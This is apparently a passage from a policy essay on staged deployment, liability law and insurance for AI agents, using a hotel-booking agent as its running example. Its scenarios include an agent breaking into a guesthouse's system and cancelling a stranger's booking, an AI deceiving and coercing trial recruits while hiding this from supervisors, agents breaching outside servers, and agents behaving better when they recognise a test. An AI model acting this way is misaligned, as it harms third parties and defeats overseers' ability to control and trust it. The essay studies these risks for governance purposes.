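GPT-2's reviewers asked what people would do with its text. Reviewers of an agent also have to ask what it will do on its own and with which tools. A sensible scheme would therefore expand the group of people who can use the agent separately from the set of actions it can take without approval. The table sketches such a scheme for a hotel-booking agent.

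| Step | What the agent may do | What to check before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed test | Use imitation websites and payments, with no internet connection | Whether it tries to escape, carries out harmful requests or exceeds limits that the prompt does not mention |
| Use by the developer's staff | Search real sites, but not pay or submit forms | Whether monitors catch deliberate violations and staff can stop every copy |
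| A few travel companies | Book within a spending cap, with a person confirming each payment | Wrong bookings, including those discovered weeks later, and resistance to planted instructions |
| General release | The same, for any deployer that keeps the cap and the confirmation step | Attacks in real use, harm that outsiders report, and how often users catch deliberate errors |
| More autonomy | Pay small, refundable amounts without confirmation | Losses compared with similar bookings that a person confirmed |

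The developer can carry out the first two checks but not all of the others. The same model can behave very differently in different agents, so a travel company has to test the agent it has built. It should also start again, at least briefly, when the developer replaces the underlying model, because a good record with the old model is only weak evidence about the new one.

Each step has to be large enough to reveal the errors that matter. If an agent makes a wrong, nonrefundable payment with probability p on each booking, and the errors are independent, the chance of seeing at least one in n bookings is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If the true rate is one in 2,000, a trial of 1,000 bookings has only a 39% chance of revealing the problem, and a company would need about 6,000 bookings for a 95% chance. If the people checking the bookings notice only half of the errors, it would need about 12,000 for the same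 chance. A general release with a million bookings in its first month would produce about 500 wrong payments.

Even a large trial can underestimate the danger of an agent, because conditions change as more people use it. A dishonest hotel has little reason to plant instructions for an agent with a few thousand users, but a good reason once it has millions. Early partners are also likely to be more careful than later customers. Outside testers can imitate attackers during the trial, but they will miss some attacks, so monitoring has to continue after general release.

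Whoever controls each stage of a release should decide in advance which results would stop the next stage and which would reverse the last one. A travel company might go back to requiring confirmation for every payment if more than one in 1,000 bookings is wrong in any week, or after a single leak of passport details. It can do this quickly if its own software controls the agent's permission to pay. If the developer has to change the model instead, the agent may keep paying for hotel rooms without confirmation until the change is made.

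## Economic models of liability

How cautiously a travel company sets those limits depends partly on who pays for a wrong booking. A confirmation step can save the company money if it bears the loss, but if customers bear it, the company gains little and gets complaints about delay. Economists have studied this effect for more than fifty years, mostly for car accidents, pollution and faulty products. An AI agent has no money of its own to lose, and Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the incentives used on human agents will work on artificial ones. Liability therefore has to influence the developer and the deployer.

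### When a precaution is worth its cost

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) sets out the standard model. A company spends x on care, the chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm, which is the chance of an accident multiplied by the size of the harm. If a precaution is all-or-nothing, this means taking it when it costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

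Suppose a developer's agents have a 1% chance each year of doing $10 billion of harm to outsiders, perhaps by disabling a country's payment systems. A better containment system would cost $50 million a year and cut that chance to 0.4%. Expected harm would fall by $60 million a year, from $100 million to $40 million. Society would gain a net $10 million a year, so the developer should buy the system. But a developer that owes nothing to the people its agents harm has no financial reason to buy it.

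### Negligence and strict liability

Either liability rule gives a developer that can pay damages in full a reason to buy the system. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $100 million a year in damages without the system. With it, the developer expects to pay $90 million in total, $50 million for the system and $40 million in damages. Under negligence, a well-informed court would treat failing to buy the system as careless. A developer that buys it pays $50 million and owes nothing for the accidents that still happen.

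Because of that remaining $40 million of expected harm, the two rules allow different amounts of risky activity, as Shavell (1980) first showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Suppose the agents earn the developer $70 million a year before safety costs and benefit nobody else. With the system in place, running them costs society $90 million, so they should not run. Under negligence, the developer pays only $50 million of that and makes a $20 million profit. Under strict liability, it would pay the full $90 million, lose $20 million and shut the agents down. The difference matters for agents because a company can easily run more copies, and a court hearing a negligence case will ask whether the company ran its agents carefully but seldom whether it should have run so many.

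Negligence also requires a court to know more than strict liability does. Besides the harm and its cause, the court must establish what the developer did and what it should have done, which depends on how much each precaution reduces the risk. Shavell shows that if courts make mistakes about this, companies may take excessive care to avoid being wrongly found negligent. They may also neglect kinds of care that a court can't observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror, and a developer's equivalent might be how attentively its staff read test transcripts.

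The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) makes a related argument for strict liability in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. A company can avoid a negligence verdict by following established safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. Weil argues that only strict liability rewards a developer for finding better methods.

The main economic argument for negligence over strict liability is that victims who expect full compensation have less reason to be careful. Courts can partly solve this by denying compensation to careless victims, such as a user who gave an agent a credit card without a spending limit. The argument is weak for third parties, who can take almost no precautions.

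### When the developer cannot pay

The example so far assumes that the developer can pay $10 billion. If it has only $2 billion, it is judgment-proof for the rest, meaning a court cannot collect it. The developer's expected loss under strict liability is then 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million a year. The containment system would reduce this to $8 million. The developer would spend $50 million to save $12 million, so it declines to use the system, although the benefit to society is the same as before.

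The table compares developers of three sizes. Each pair of figures shows a developer's expected yearly cost in millions of dollars, first without the system and then with it.

| What the developer can pay | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 100 or 90: buys | 100 or 50: buys |
| $6 billion | 60 or 74: declines | 60 or 50: buys |
| $2 billion | 20 or 58: declines | 20 or 50: declines |

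Negligence works better than strict liability for the middle developer. Buying the system frees it from all liability under negligence, but only makes a payout less likely under strict liability. In this example, the developer needs at least $5 billion before it will buy the system under negligence, and about $8.3 billion under strict liability. Strict liability is therefore not always the tougher rule, although it still does more to discourage activities that aren't worth their risk.

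Shavell discusses several remedies. Courts can hold a richer party liable if it has some control over the party that causes harm, as they do with employers and employees. A minimum-assets rule can keep poorer companies out of a risky business, but it also excludes some whose work would be worth the risk. The state can also charge a tax equal to the expected harm. The $2 billion developer could not pay $10 billion in damages, but it could pay a yearly tax of $100 million, and it would buy the system because that would cut the tax to $40 million. The tax works only if the government can estimate the risk before any harm occurs.

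### What insurance would change

Compulsory insurance could have the same effect without a government estimate. Suppose the law required the developer to insure against the full $10 billion, and the insurer charged exactly the expected loss. The premium would be $100 million a year without the containment system and $40 million with it. The developer would spend $50 million to save $60 million, and its lack of assets would no longer affect that decision.

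It wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily. Without insurance, it expects to lose $20 million a year, while insurance and the system together would cost $90 million. Most of the extra $70 million would pay for the system, which mainly protects other people.

The result depends on the insurer noticing whether the developer has the system and reducing the premium if it does. If the premium is $100 million either way, the system saves the developer nothing. Without insurance it would have saved $12 million, so compulsory insurance makes the developer less careful. Shavell finds that in such cases it can even be better to ban liability insurance. An insurer could make the developer pay the first $2 billion of any loss, but that only restores the $12 million saving. A legislature might still prefer badly priced insurance to none, because victims would receive full compensation.

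### How insurers treated AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Insurers are a long way from offering that policy. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), most of the risk from AI agents falls under "silent coverage", meaning existing policies for cyber incidents, professional mistakes or general liability that may cover an agent's errors although insurers set the premiums without considering agents. A travel company with such a policy gets no discount for adding a spending cap, so its insurance probably makes it less careful.

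Insurers may also be underestimating the danger. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

Some insurers, including W. R. Berkley, have responded by filing policy wording that excludes losses from AI, and most of the filings have won approval. An exclusion protects the insurer from a risk it cannot price, but it leaves the insured company to pay from its own assets. If these are small, victims go uncompensated.

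A smaller market covers AI explicitly. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) sorts AI losses into those that insurers explicitly cover, those that older policies may cover without mentioning AI, those that insurers exclude, and those that ordinary private insurance can't handle. Among the insurers that offer explicit cover, Munich Re concentrates on models that perform badly or get worse over time, Armilla on fabricated answers and broader AI liability, and Apollo ibott on autonomous systems.

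Pricing is difficult partly because past claims go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues point out that the length of task an agent can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. An insurer that waited for five years of claims, as it might with a new type of car, would be basing its prices on agents that nobody uses any more.

Many losses could also happen at once, because three companies supply the models for over 80% of deployments. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 travel companies, each with a 1% chance of a large loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and set money aside for them. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and it has a hidden flaw, the insurer might receive no claims for decades and then 1,000 in a week. The average number of claims per year is the same, but the second pattern could bankrupt the insurer.

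Trout and colleagues suggest basing insurance prices on tests of the agent itself, much as some cyber insurers use the results of simulated attacks. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to supply the missing calculation, which estimates an insurer's expected losses from records of what an agent did and where it worked. This approach looks promising for errors that are frequent enough to count, such as wrong bookings, but much less so for a disaster that has never happened, especially if agents behave better when they recognise a test.

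Trout and colleagues think insurers could cover a single company for several billion dollars by 2030 if they share data and agree on standards. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in that outcome, though the co-authors include people from several established insurers. Trout and colleagues still expect the largest disasters to require other arrangements, such as a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers it covers, or a government backstop.

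### Developers, deployers and people outside the contract

With agents, several parties could often have prevented the same loss. Suppose instructions planted on hotel pages cost each of 1,000 travel companies $20,000 a year. A company could prevent this with its own filter for $8,000. The developer could prevent it for all of them by retraining the model for $1 million a year, or $1,000 per company, so it would be wasteful for the companies to do the work.

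According to the Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, it may not matter much whom the law holds liable if bargaining is easy. Suppose travel companies have to compensate their customers. Each would pay the developer up to $8,000 extra for a resistant model, so the developer has a good reason to build one. A contract can also shift the loss to the developer, if the developer promises to reimburse the travel companies for certain failures.

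In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) gives reasons to doubt that such bargaining will work well. Experiments have not supported the theorem, and even a developer can't fully predict how its agent will behave. The travel company therefore can't tell whether the resistant model is worth an extra $8,000. Herbosch concludes that developers need liability as well as market pressure, and that strict liability is probably best for highly complex uses such as self-driving cars. He favors a more flexible standard for deployers, which would require more care the more the developer has told them about the agent's limits. This gives developers a reason to explain their agents clearly.

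Third parties and the developer cannot bargain at all, because they know nothing of each other before the harm occurs. Shavell's model treats customers and third parties separately for this reason. Customers who know that a product is risky will pay less for it, so its maker loses money even without liability. Third parties buy nothing, so the harm they suffer does not affect the price. The economic case for liability, and for strict liability in particular, is therefore strongest when an agent harms third parties.

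Splitting damages between companies can weaken each one's incentive to prevent harm. Suppose both the developer and the deployer in the $10 billion example can pay, and strict liability always splits the damages equally. The containment system would then save the developer only $30 million a year, so the developer would not spend $50 million on it unless the deployer contributed. A negligence rule avoids this problem because a developer that is the only careless party owes all the damages. This is a reason to make the party best able to prevent a harm liable for all of it, when a court can identify that party.

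### Damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

Some harms are too large for any company or insurer to pay for, and the very worst might leave no courts to hear a claim. Weil proposes making companies pay for these risks earlier, when an agent does smaller harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe. In addition to compensation, the company would pay punitive damages equal to the expected cost of the catastrophe it risked.

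In Weil's example, an AI system recruits people for a clinical trial of a risky drug. When honest recruitment fails, it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million altogether. The jury decides that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages.

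Real cases would be more complicated than this example, in which the smaller harm is certain to occur. If a dangerous system had only a one-in-ten chance of causing the smaller harm, the award would have to be ten times larger to deter the developer equally. Many developers could not pay the resulting $20 billion, so the award would again fail to deter them adequately.

Weil acknowledges obstacles in existing American law. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to set them at a large multiple of the compensation (here, 200 times). Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that courts' estimates of catastrophic risk would vary wildly, and that companies might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety research. Weil replies that every policy on catastrophic risk relies on some estimate of how large the risk is, and that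 a jury has an advantage over a regulator because it has seen how a particular system failed.

The estimate would still be very uncertain. The Hugging Face breach is roughly the kind of event Weil has in mind, since it did limited damage but showed that agents would attack outsiders. A jury could reasonably have put the chance of a trillion-dollar outcome at one in a thousand, which implies punitive damages of $1 billion, or at one in a million, which implies $1 million.

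The proposal also depends on smaller accidents happening before a catastrophe. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his longer paper, Weil accepts that the proposal would work badly if developers expected few such accidents. Developers might also learn to prevent embarrassing small failures without much reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil would therefore tie damages to how much preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk.

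Weil combines punitive damages with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. He was still advocating this package in a Harvard Law School talk in February 2026. A developer could not deploy a model without either finding an insurer to cover it or setting aside enough capital of its own. Few insurers will cover AI at all, so the rule could currently amount to a ban on the most capable models. Weil might consider that appropriate for a model whose risk nobody will underwrite, but a legislature should recognise that it could be voting for a ban.

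Trout would make the government the insurer. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on a survey of experts, including the developers. The survey would reward answers that are more common than the respondents predicted, which is meant to make honesty the best strategy. The fees would help pay for safety research. Unlike damages, the fee would be paid before any harm occurs, so it works on companies with limited assets and doesn't depend on an accident happening first as a warning. The proposal's weakness is that honest experts can still be wrong, and Trout accepts that the survey method needs more testing.

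### Liability or safety rules

A regulator could also just order the developer to buy the $50 million containment system. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that decide which approach works better:

- whether companies or the regulator know more about the risk
- whether companies could pay for the harm
- whether victims would actually sue
- how much each approach costs to run.

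These factors conflict for AI agents. Developers know far more than regulators about their own models, which favours liability. For example, a regulator might require the system when it would cut the yearly risk only from 1% to 0.7%, wasting $20 million a year. But the worst harms exceed what companies can pay, and victims often don't know that an agent was involved, which favours safety rules.

In a second 1984 article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell finds that it is generally best to use liability and regulation together. Rules set a minimum that even a company without assets must meet, and liability encourages richer companies to go further when they know of a precaution that the regulator doesn't. For agents, it would be sensible to rely mostly on liability for wrong bookings, and to require containment and testing where the possible damage far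 exceeds the company's assets.

### Objections and replies

**Uncertain causation.** If a passport number turns up in a criminal's hands, an agent or a hotel may have leaked it. Courts traditionally hold a company liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose an agent is responsible for 400 of 1,000 similar leaks and nobody can tell which. The chance is 40% in every case, so the developer never pays and has no reason to improve. One solution that Shavell discusses is to make the developer pay 40% of the damages in all 1,000 cases, which adds up to the harm it caused. A court would still need a decent estimate of the agent's share, which is hard to produce without logs.

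A related problem is harm that nobody traces to its source. If victims identify the responsible company in only one case out of five, the company should pay five times the harm in the case where it is identified. This argument for extra damages is stronger for companies that conceal incidents than for those that report them.

Lawsuits are expensive and take years, while developers release new models every few months. Weil answers that companies respond to the damages they expect, so a legislature can influence them immediately by making the rules clear in advance. This argument is persuasive about established companies, but less so about start-ups that may not exist by the time of the verdict.

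Cost is the harder problem. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that victims receive. Small losses rarely reach court. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) recounts how, in February 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission. No sensible person would sue over that amount, so if the same fault affected a million users, it would cause $31 million of harm with almost no threat of individual lawsuits. Automatic refunds or a fine from a regulator would deal with such losses better.

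Herbosch worries that liability could discourage useful tools, because they also benefit people who never pay for them. A developer that pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may give up on a worthwhile product. He would therefore lighten the developer's burden, though he recognises that simply cutting damages would leave victims with losses they couldn't have prevented.

The earlier example shows why a subsidy is better than reduced liability. Suppose the agents that earn $70 million a year also bring $40 million of benefits to others. They are now worth running, since their total benefit of $110 million exceeds the $90 million cost, but the developer would still shut them down under strict liability. Halving the damages would keep them running, but the developer would then save only $30 million by using the containment system, so it wouldn't buy one. A subsidy of $25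 million with full liability would keep both the agents and the system. Weil also prefers subsidies for this reason. Subsidies are harder politically, because a legislature can reduce liability without spending public money.

A small group that publishes an open-weight model for anyone to download may have no assets for a court to collect, so the threat of damages will hardly affect it. Requiring insurance before publication would have more effect, but the group can't charge users enough to cover the premium. An insurer would also have to price the risk of every use by strangers for as long as copies exist, and would probably refuse. The requirement would then shut out small developers of harmless models along with developers of dangerous ones.

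Courts could instead hold the companies that deploy the model liable, since they often have money and control what the agent can access. This works when the deployer is a travel company but not when it is an anonymous criminal. Weil thinks a large company such as Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used its published model to build a weapon, but not if publishing the model only pushed competitors into taking more risks. He accepts that open models may need direct regulation, which seems right for dangerous models from developers with few assets.

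### Where the numbers come from

The figures in these examples are assumptions, and small changes in them can change the conclusions. If the developer's yearly risk without the containment system were 0.8% instead of 1%, the system would prevent $40 million of expected harm and would no longer be worth $50 million. Nobody can currently measure the chance of a $10 billion accident that precisely.

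The models also assume that managers compare expected costs and act on the result. Some managers will be overconfident, or will care more about launching before a competitor than about a lawsuit in five years. The theory is useful for predicting the direction of an effect, such as that a company that can't pay damages will take less care, but not its size. Whether a new liability rule would cut accidents by 2% or by half depends on how companies respond in practice. Researchers have measured such responses among drivers and doctors.

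## Existing law on harm caused by agents

No court can order an AI agent to pay damages, because the law does not recognise an agent as a person, company or other body that can own property, owe a duty or defend a lawsuit. In 2024, Air Canada argued that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and held the airline responsible. An article on AI agents in Solicitors Journal describes the same approach in older cases about trading software and car-park ticket machines, in which judges focused on the people and companies behind the machine.

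The open questions are which person or company pays and what the victim has to prove, and the answers depend heavily on who the victim is. In the example of the $900 hotel room, the victim is a user who has a contract with the travel company that deployed the agent. Suppose the agent finds every cheap hotel full, breaks into the booking system of a small guesthouse and cancels a stranger's reservation to free a room. It corrupts the guesthouse's records, which cost $20,000 to restore. The guesthouse has never dealt with the user, the travel company or the developer.

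### Contract and agency law

The user first needs to know whether the hotel can keep the money. In the United States, the E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers contracts made by an "electronic agent", a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because such a program made it, if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act leaves courts to decide when an action is attributable to that person.

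Agency law, the body of rules about people who act for others, offers a partial answer. It distinguishes actual authority, which is what the user allowed, from apparent authority, which is what the other side reasonably believed the user allowed, based on the user's words or conduct. A user who typed "book a good hotel" and supplied a card number has probably authorised the $900 room, whatever price they had in mind. If they typed a $250 limit, the agent had no actual authority to exceed it. But the hotel never saw the limit, and could argue that a valid card and a completed form looked like permission. That argument should fail if the hotel planted the instruction that caused the booking.

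*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a real dispute of this kind, which The New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to buy a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. When he told the organisers he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. He had authorised the agent to arrange access but had never seen the sponsorship, so a court could have found for either side.

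A party to a contract can sometimes escape it by showing that the other side knew it rested on a mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to deal at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when two programs trade with each other. The majority looked to what the programmer knew when writing the program. This works for software with fixed rules, but nobody wrote a rule that led to the $900 room, so asking what the programmer knew would reveal very little.

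The user can also sue the travel company, but must prove that it broke a promise and that this caused a loss. The claim often fails because of the company's terms, which may promise only reasonable efforts, cap the refund or make the user responsible for every completed booking. Consumer law overrides some of these clauses. The company may also argue that the user lost less than $650, because a $900 room is usually better than a $250 one.

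The guesthouse has no contract to enforce, but it might try vicarious liability, the rule that makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit at work. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of practitioners and academics, addressed this in a non-binding statement in July 2026 on AI harms under the private law of England and Wales. According to Solicitors Journal's summary, vicarious liability is hard to apply directly to an AI system because the system is not a legal person, but an employer can still be liable when a human employee does wrong by using AI at work. The guesthouse would therefore have to find a clerk who misused the agent, and there may not be one.

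### Negligence

Negligence doesn't require a contract, but the guesthouse would have to prove that the travel company or the developer owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure foreseeably caused its loss. The UK statement and a May 2026 discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority both discuss negligence for cases where no contract applies. Both found that contract and negligence law can deal with many cases involving agents but need some adaptation. The Singapore paper collects views from government, academia, lawyers and industry, and reaches no firm conclusions.

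American courts sometimes judge reasonable care by the Learned Hand test, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents. Suppose the travel company could have confined the agent to a list of approved websites for $500, and this would have removed a 5% chance of the $20,000 loss. The expected harm is $1,000, which is more than the precaution would have cost, so the company was careless under this test. A small guesthouse would have difficulty estimating the 5%, because the travel company and the developer have the logs and test results, and the guesthouse would need an expert to interpret them.

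Foreseeability is also in dispute. Yao points out that a developer can't predict which error a model will make, and a user can't predict how an agent will pursue a vague goal. Some scholars reply that courts should ask only whether errors of that general kind were foreseeable. Yao accepts this as a reason to impose some duty of care, but not as a way to divide the blame between a developer and a deployer. Since July 2026, it has been much easier to prove that such errors are foreseeable in general, because OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of their own agents breaking into third parties' systems.

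Causation may be the hardest element. Even if the developer trained its model carelessly, a carefully trained one might have broken in too. Herbosch suggests borrowing the medical malpractice rule on lost chances of recovery, which works much like the proportional damages that Shavell discusses. If better training would have had a 40% chance of preventing the break-in, the guesthouse would receive 40% of its loss, or $8,000, instead of nothing.

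Whether or not AI is involved, American and English courts generally don't award damages in negligence for a purely financial loss unless the parties had a special relationship. The user's overpayment is purely financial, so the user is mostly confined to contract law. To recover in negligence, the guesthouse would have to argue that corrupting its records damaged its property, and courts have been inconsistent about whether damage to data counts as property damage.

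Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else shares the fault.

AB 316 therefore has a limited effect. It stops the travel company from arguing that the agent, rather than the company, caused the harm. But it creates no new right to sue, and the guesthouse still has to prove carelessness. The company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable because no reasonable company would have expected an agent to attack a guesthouse. This is close to the defence that AB 316 rules out, and judges will have to decide how to tell the two apart.

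In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove causation. If a victim proved that a company had breached certain duties of care, a court could have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's output unless the company disproved it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and no equivalent has replaced it for negligence claims.

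### Product liability

Product liability also protects people who have no contract with the maker. In the United States, the guesthouse would have to show that the agent is a product, that it was defective when it left the maker's control, and that the defect caused the damage.

American law distinguishes manufacturing defects from design defects. A maker is strictly liable for a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked brake disc in one car. If the whole model has weak brakes, that is a design defect, and the victim usually has to show that the maker could reasonably have made the design safer. An agent's harmful behaviour usually comes from its training, which every copy shares, so courts are likely to call it a design defect. The victim's claim would then be much like one for negligence. Herbosch would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers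 strictly liable for it.

Makers must also warn about dangers. A warning might help the travel company, which could then restrict the agent, but the guesthouse would never see the warning.

The company that makes the finished agent may not have made the model. The model's developer could cite the DrugAgent and STELLA experiment, in which the same model was far safer in one agent than in the other, to argue that its model was a sound component in a badly built product. The travel company would blame the model, and the guesthouse would have to pay experts to find out who was right.

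The EU's new Product Liability Directive resolves some of these questions by expressly treating software and AI systems as products and making manufacturers strictly liable for damage caused by defects. It covers products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A directive binds only governments, so a victim in a country that misses the deadline could not enforce it directly against a developer.

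The directive also includes some of the withdrawn proposal's measures to help victims with evidence. If a manufacturer refuses to obey a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the link is likely.

Even so, the directive would help neither victim here. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they don't use for professional purposes. The $900 is a purely financial loss, and the guesthouse's records are professional data. A traveller could claim if the agent deleted their family photographs. Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state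 removes that defence. A developer might well use it when its agent behaves in a way that no researcher had seen before.

### Why hacking law requires a person's intent

The guesthouse's complaint sounds most like hacking. The main American law on hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. A victim can also sue under the Act, but must usually show a loss of at least $5,000. The guesthouse can easily show that loss, but it will struggle to name a defendant who intended the unauthorised access.

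The agent can't be the defendant because it isn't a person. The user only wanted a room. The travel company and the developer did not choose the guesthouse as a target, and probably learned of the break-in afterwards. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that federal prosecutors must be prepared to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for the recent break-ins as the law stands. A victim bringing a civil claim under the Act must also prove a violation, so that claim would fail for the same reason.

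Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said at a Senate hearing in September that the reports on the Hugging Face breach would read something like a criminal indictment, complete with a confession, if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". A company can be guilty of a crime that an employee intentionally commits while doing the company's work. When an agent does the same work and causes the victim the same harm, there is no human intent for a court to attribute to the company.

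Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), however, argue in *AI Gone Rogue*, a note for the law firm Ballard Spahr, that a company could violate a provision of the Act about recklessness by switching off a model's safeguards, telling the model to exploit software and leaving it a connection to the outside world. But the provision covers someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer and then recklessly causes damage, such as a hacker who enters a server on purpose and crashes it by accident. As the blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* argues, it does not cover a company that carelessly lets an agent enter a server.

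The precedents in the note have the same limit, because in both cases a person had deliberately sent code to other people's computers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had meant their agents to stay inside a test. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers and did more damage than he expected. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that damaged a car's system.

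Another argument is that companies now know what their agents can do. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks only the first company to suffer such an incident could claim ignorance. But knowing that agents sometimes break into computers is different from knowing that a particular run is entering a particular computer without permission. That general knowledge is better evidence of recklessness, and it would also help a negligence claim.

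Before the recent break-ins, Sacharoff's *Criminal Trespass and Computer Crime* criticized courts and scholars for concentrating on the words "without authorization" and neglecting the defendant's state of mind. In cases involving agents, that state of mind decides the outcome. President Trump's June executive order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to hack. That covers a criminal who tells an agent to break in, but an executive order can't remove the intent requirement from a statute. Sokhansanj's *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (2026) suggests that Congress may need to act.

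### Amazon against Perplexity

The most important American decision on agents so far concerns a different issue under the same Act, the meaning of "access". Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity that it did not authorise AI products to use its store. Perplexity let users send the assistant there anyway, and declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025.

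In March 2026 a district judge barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon while the case continued. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on an older case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, and found strong evidence that Perplexity had accessed the site without authorisation after Amazon told it to stop. A user's permission was not enough if the website had refused.

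The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on August 4. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win because the assistant is a tool and the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon. The reasoning depended on how the product works. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the browser on the user's device contacts Amazon. The result might differ for an agent that runs on its developer's servers and contacts websites from there.

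The court limited its decision to these facts and expressly declined to set a general rule for agents. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the court also did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorisation or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on September 10 the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant. The ruling concerned only a temporary ban, so Amazon can continue its lawsuit in the district court.

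The decision weakens the guesthouse's position because whoever accessed its system lacked the intent that the Act requires. If the agent worked through the user's browser, the user accessed the system but intended only to book a room. If the agent ran on the travel company's servers, the company may have accessed the system, but it did not intend to.

The ruling also leaves users at legal risk. The judges worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an agent, but noted that Amazon may still control access through its terms of service. In comments on *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue Perplexity's users instead. He sees problems either way. People could break a contract just by sending an agent to a site whose terms they hadn't read, but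 a site that has clearly refused agents also has a fair claim to legal support.

### Other cases, and how many concern agents

Most of the other well-known cases are about what an AI system wrote.

| Case | What the AI system did | Agent or text | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Canada, 2024) | A chatbot wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight | Text | The airline had to pay him about C$650 in damages; small-claims decision that does not bind other courts |
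| Google's AI summaries (Germany, June 2026) | A search engine showed false statements in its own words | Text | Google liable; the ruling may not be the last word |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (US) | A companion chatbot allegedly encouraged a teenager's self-harm | Text | A judge let most claims proceed in 2025, including product liability; settled in January 2026 |
| *Mobley v. Workday* (US) | Software screened job applicants for employers | Automated decisions, not a modern agent | A judge let discrimination claims proceed in 2024 and a group claim on age in 2025; neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated |
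| *Amazon v. Perplexity* (US) | An assistant shopped on a site that had refused it | Agent | Temporary ban lifted in August 2026; main claims undecided |

Cases about AI-generated text help predict how judges will treat agents. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports a German case in which Google argued that users can check its AI summaries for themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The court disagreed and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. That defence is even weaker for a travel company whose agent pays before the user sees the price. But Google published the false statements itself, whereas a model's developer may have had no part in a booking made by a travel company's agent.

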